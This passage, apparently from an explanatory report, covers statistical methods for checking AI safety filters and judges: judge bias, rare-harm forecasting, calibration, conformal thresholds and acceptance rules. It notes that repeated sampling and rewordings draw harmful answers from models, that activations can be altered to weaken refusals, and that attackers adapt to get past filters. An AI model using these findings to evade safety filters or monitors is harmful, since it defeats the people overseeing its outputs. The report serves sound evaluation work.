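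*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real comparison that the same problem reversed. Fiedler had language models judge whether two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, had answered exam questions correctly. He scored each judge by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging Qwen but only 0.09 when judging Gemma, with an interval that included zero. A comparison that uses the same judge error rates for both models can therefore have the wrong sign. In one case, the estimate was confidently negative when the true difference was positive.

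Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's quality separately for each model, with an interval for the difference. Doing so requires human labels for every model, which removes much of the saving. He also tests a method called PPI++, which starts from human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human rate on labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on labelled sample)

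The method chooses λ, the weight given to the judge's correction, to reduce the variance. Suppose human reviewers label 1.2 per cent of a random sample harmful, the judge flags 3.4 per cent of that sample and 3.0 per cent of all outputs, and λ is 0.3. The judge's rate is 0.4 percentage points higher in the sample than across all outputs, so the estimate is 1.2 − 0.3 × 0.4, or 1.08 per cent. In Fiedler's simulations, the coverage of the method's intervals stayed close to the stated level even with poor judges, because each model had its own human labels. Lee and colleagues point out that methods of this kind can be biased if the labelled sample comes from a different population.

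For a decision about its own traffic, the company can avoid most of these assumptions with a stratified audit. The judge divides outputs into flagged and unflagged groups, and people label a random sample from each. The estimate needs no assumptions about the judge's error rates, and a bad judge only makes it less precise.

### Behaviours too rare to observe

Some harms are too rare to show up reliably in a random sample of practical size. If a chatbot answers a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, users receive one harmful answer a day on average, but a test of 10,000 answers will almost certainly contain none. Researchers have tried forecasting such harms from milder signs and making them more common during the test.

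Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast from the probability that a given request produces the behaviour, which can be above zero even if the behaviour never appears in testing. They look at the riskiest requests and predict how much riskier the worst one would be in a larger set. If p is the probability for the riskiest 1 in n requests, they assume that −ln p falls as a power of n. For example, if it halves with each tenfold increase:

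| Requests | −ln p for the riskiest | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |

They fit the line to the ten riskiest requests in the test. They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

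Errors of that size are acceptable for an early warning but not for checking a limit of 1 in 10,000. The forecasts also depend on later requests coming from the same population as the original test set. Jones and colleagues checked them only on sets at most a thousand times larger than the original. Most of these checks measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because sampling many full answers to every request would have taken too much computation.

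Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make harmful answers more common. They alter the model's activations to weaken its refusals, sample answers from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

This is called importance sampling. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 2,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer. As in the stratified audit, the weights correct for the oversampling. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

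Sampling only one answer per request can make a model look much safer than it is. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it produced its most likely answer. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74 per cent of the requests received at least one harmful answer. Small changes in wording also mattered. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer rose from less than one in a million to 19 per cent in the worst of 25 rewordings.

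The risk estimates could also predict the highest risk in a set of new requests. If a share F of tested requests has a risk at or below some level, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds that level is 1 − Fⁿ. This worked well on 7,725 reworded requests, but the random split put rewordings of the same 309 requests in both the test set and the "new" set. A real deployment would also bring new kinds of request. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. Its estimates far below 1 in 10,000 remain unconfirmed because the comparison used only 10,000 ordinary samples per request.

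Other methods work without building an unsafe version. Eshra and colleagues split a rare event into stages. If 10 per cent of prompts produce a fairly long reply, 10 per cent of those produce a very long one, and 40 per cent of those produce an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long reply is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.4 per cent. Their method searches near the prompts that passed one stage for ones that might pass the next, and it needs as few as 200 evaluations. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model but regularly shifts sampling effort towards partly written answers that seem more likely to become harmful.

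*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) recommends forecasting to anticipate when failures might emerge at scale, and direct estimation to get precise probabilities for individual events. Neither can replace an audit of real traffic, because neither shows how often users will send risky requests.

### Measuring calibration

If the decision depends on each case's probability, the developer also has to measure calibration. Van Calster and colleagues describe four increasingly strict levels of calibration.

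Mean calibration, or calibration in the large, compares the total number of predicted events with the total observed. ADNEX failed this test by 23 per cent (95 per cent interval 17 to 29 per cent). The calibration intercept measures the same problem in log-odds. For ADNEX it was 0.81, so the odds should be about e^0.81, or 2.2, times higher on average. A patient with a stated risk of 10 per cent would then have a corrected risk of about 20 per cent.

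Weak calibration also requires the right spread of probabilities. Statisticians measure this by fitting the Platt scaling formula to the test data. The fitted multiplier on the log-odds is called the calibration slope, and a slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of zero, for example, a stated 99 per cent should be 91 per cent. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, so its spread was about right. Its main fault was underestimating the risk overall.

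So far, "calibration" has meant moderate calibration. Strong calibration requires predicted risk to match the observed rate for every combination of features, which Van Calster and colleagues consider unachievable in practice. A realistic substitute is to check calibration in subgroups chosen in advance, as they did for patients before and after menopause. For a chat filter, the subgroups might be languages, types of harm and groups of users. Pooling them can hide errors that cancel out across subgroups, as it partly did for OLMo.

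Van Calster and colleagues consider a calibration plot with confidence intervals the key tool, because a single number can't show where the probabilities are too high or too low. They advise against relying on a statistical test, because it can miss a serious error in a small sample and find a trivial error significant in a huge one. Ebrahim (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data*, compares about 30 tests and also concludes that they are insufficient without a plot.

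They recommend reporting AUROC, a smoothed calibration plot, net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each class. For comparing models on the same data, they recommend a strictly proper score such as the Brier score. The scaled Brier score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the score from always predicting the base rate, so 0 means no better than the base rate and 1 means perfect.

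Early advice was to include at least 100 to 200 cases from the smaller class, and comparing two models' calibration often takes more. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a random sample needs 100,000 outputs to include about 100 harmful ones. A stratified sample needs far fewer, but then every measure, including the calibration plot, has to use the sampling weights.

### Why ECE is a poor acceptance test

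Expected calibration error is biased upwards in small samples. Suppose a filter is perfectly calibrated and its scores are spread evenly over ten bands. Chance alone makes the observed frequency in each band differ from the stated probability, and ECE counts every difference as an error. The average result depends on the size of the test:

| Test cases | Average ECE of a perfectly calibrated filter |
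|---|---|
| 200 | 0.07 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 |
| 20,000 | 0.007 |

An ECE of 0.07 on 200 cases is therefore no evidence of miscalibration. More bands increase this bias because each band has fewer cases.

Using fewer bands can instead hide errors, because they can cancel within a band, as they did for the filter that gave every message 0.51 or 0.49. Van Calster and colleagues mention a smoothed version that avoids bands, but the result depends on how much smoothing the researcher applies.

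When harm is rare, ECE can also make a serious error look tiny. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, the filter that understated every probability tenfold has an ECE of only 0.009, because nearly all the messages have a very low risk and the gaps are small in absolute terms. A developer who required an ECE below 0.05 would accept this filter, even though there are ten times as many harmful messages as it predicts. Its scaled Brier score is 0.04, compared with 0.25 for the accurate filter. Its calibration slope is 1.13, so the spread of its predictions is nearly right, but their overall level is far too low.

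### Guarantees for a threshold

Some methods choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Conformal risk control, for example, limits the average loss on the next case. Suppose a developer wants a filter to miss at most 5 per cent of harmful messages and has 199 messages labelled as harmful. The method sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest of their scores, so the filter misses nine of the 199.

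This works because, if the next harmful message is added to the list and all 200 come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. The filter misses it only if it has one of the ten lowest scores, which has a 10/200, or 5 per cent, chance of happening. This holds even if the scores are uncalibrated or the filter is bad, though a bad filter will need such a low threshold that it flags many benign messages.

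The same idea covers losses other than misses, if a stricter threshold never increases the loss. Let B be the largest possible loss on one case and α the target. With n labelled cases, the developer picks the least strict threshold for which

(total loss on the labelled cases + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The added B allows for the worst possible result on the next case. With a target of 5 per cent and a maximum loss of 1, the developer needs at least 19 cases, even if the filter makes no errors on them.

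This guarantee holds on average over the labelled samples the developer might have drawn. Suppose the developer wants an FPR of at most 1 per cent and has 1,000 benign messages. The formula allows nine false alarms among them. But in about 46 per cent of such samples, the resulting threshold has a true FPR above 1 per cent, and the developer can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

A certified threshold, the kind that Gao used for monitors, limits this risk as well. If a threshold flags k of n benign messages, the chance that its true FPR is above α is the chance that a binomial count with n trials and probability α is at most k. The developer picks the largest k for which this is no more than 5 per cent:

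| Benign messages | False alarms allowed for a certified FPR of 1% |
|---|---|
| 298 or fewer | No threshold qualifies |
| 299 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 4 |
| 10,000 | about 83 |

The certified threshold is stricter, so it catches fewer harmful messages. With 10,000 benign messages the safety margin is small, but with 1,000 the filter can use less than half of the false alarms it is allowed.

Both guarantees require exchangeability, which means that shuffling the labelled and future cases together would not change their joint distribution. Attackers who change their methods to get past the filter break this condition, and so do new user groups and model updates. More data from the old population would not fix this. Gao's certified threshold exceeded its limit on new tasks for this kind of reason. Repeated messages from one user can also break the condition, since 1,000 messages from ten people contain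 less information than 1,000 from different people.

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee covers the average case and not each category. Suppose 90 per cent of harmful messages concern fraud and 10 per cent concern biological weapons. A filter that misses 1 per cent of the fraud and 41 per cent of the biological messages misses 5 per cent overall, so it meets the target:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05

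To guarantee 5 per cent for biological messages, the developer has to set a separate threshold for them, using at least 19 labelled biological messages for the average guarantee or 59 for a certified one. A message's category also has to be recognisable before the filter decides, because the category determines which threshold applies. If the developer divides the messages further, for example by language, each group needs its own labelled cases.

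### An acceptance rule

The company should decide in advance to compare the upper confidence limit, not the estimate, with 1 in 1,000. In its audit, the filter blocked the high group and left 999,000 outputs, of which an estimated 980 were harmful. That rate is just under 1 in 1,000, so the service would be allowed to continue if the company judged by the estimate.

The upper limit is much worse. To be 95 per cent confident about both groups together, the company can use a 97.5 per cent limit for each. At those limits, there could be as many as 1,900 harmful outputs in the middle group and 3,500 in the low group, or about 5.4 in every 1,000 outputs that reach users, so the service fails.

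Collecting more labels would probably not be enough, since the middle group's estimate alone nearly reaches the limit. The company could instead block the middle group as well, losing about 48,000 good outputs a week. Only the low group would then reach users, and 3,000 clean labels from it would show that its rate is below 1 in 1,000. Whether losing those good outputs is acceptable depends on the value of the service, which the audit can't determine.

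Van Calster and colleagues call for more published protocols, written in advance, to prevent researchers from adjusting an evaluation until it gives a good result. For the company, a protocol could look like this:

| Item | What the company fixes before the test |
|---|---|
| Decision | Continue the service, or suspend it |
| Population | All outputs that reach users in the week of the test |
| Measure | Share of those outputs that are harmful under the written policy |
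| Limit | Upper 95% confidence limit below 1 in 1,000 |
| Labels | Two trained reviewers per output, with a third if they disagree |
| Sample | 3,000 random low-scoring outputs, none harmful |
| Categories | A separate limit for each severe type of harm |
| Inconclusive result | Suspend the service until a new version passes |

A company might prefer to allow a second sample after a failure. Each test must then be stricter to keep the total chance of wrongly passing below 5 per cent. If each test uses a 97.5 per cent confidence limit, each sample needs about 3,700 clean labels instead of 3,000.

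The separate limits can require many labels. If biological harm must be below 1 in 100,000 outputs, a random sample needs 300,000 outputs, all labeled harmless. For harms this rare, the company will usually have to combine a smaller audit with targeted attacks and the rare-event methods above, and accept that its conclusion depends partly on assumptions it hasn't tested.

### Testing again after a change

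An acceptance decision applies to one version of the system and one population. The company should repeat the test when it changes the model, the filter, the model's instructions or the policy that defines harm, and when it opens the service to new users. Since thresholds can fail without any visible change in AUROC, a stable AUROC isn't a reason to skip the test.

After a model update, the company can retest a prompt filter on stored, labelled prompts, but it has to label a fresh sample of outputs because the new model writes new ones. If it uses a judge, it also has to measure the judge's errors on the new model's outputs.

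Traffic can also change even when the company has changed nothing, so the traffic needs regular audits. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 random unblocked outputs every week. If the rate of harm rises to 1 in 100, they will almost certainly find a harmful output in the first week. At 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding one is 63 per cent a week, and at 1 in 10,000 it is about 10 per cent.

The company can combine labels from clean weeks as long as the system and its traffic stay the same. After 30 clean weeks it would have 30,000 clean labels, enough to show that the average rate over the period was below 1 in 10,000. If it replaces the model after week 20, the first 20,000 labels apply only to the old model, and the count for the new one starts from zero.
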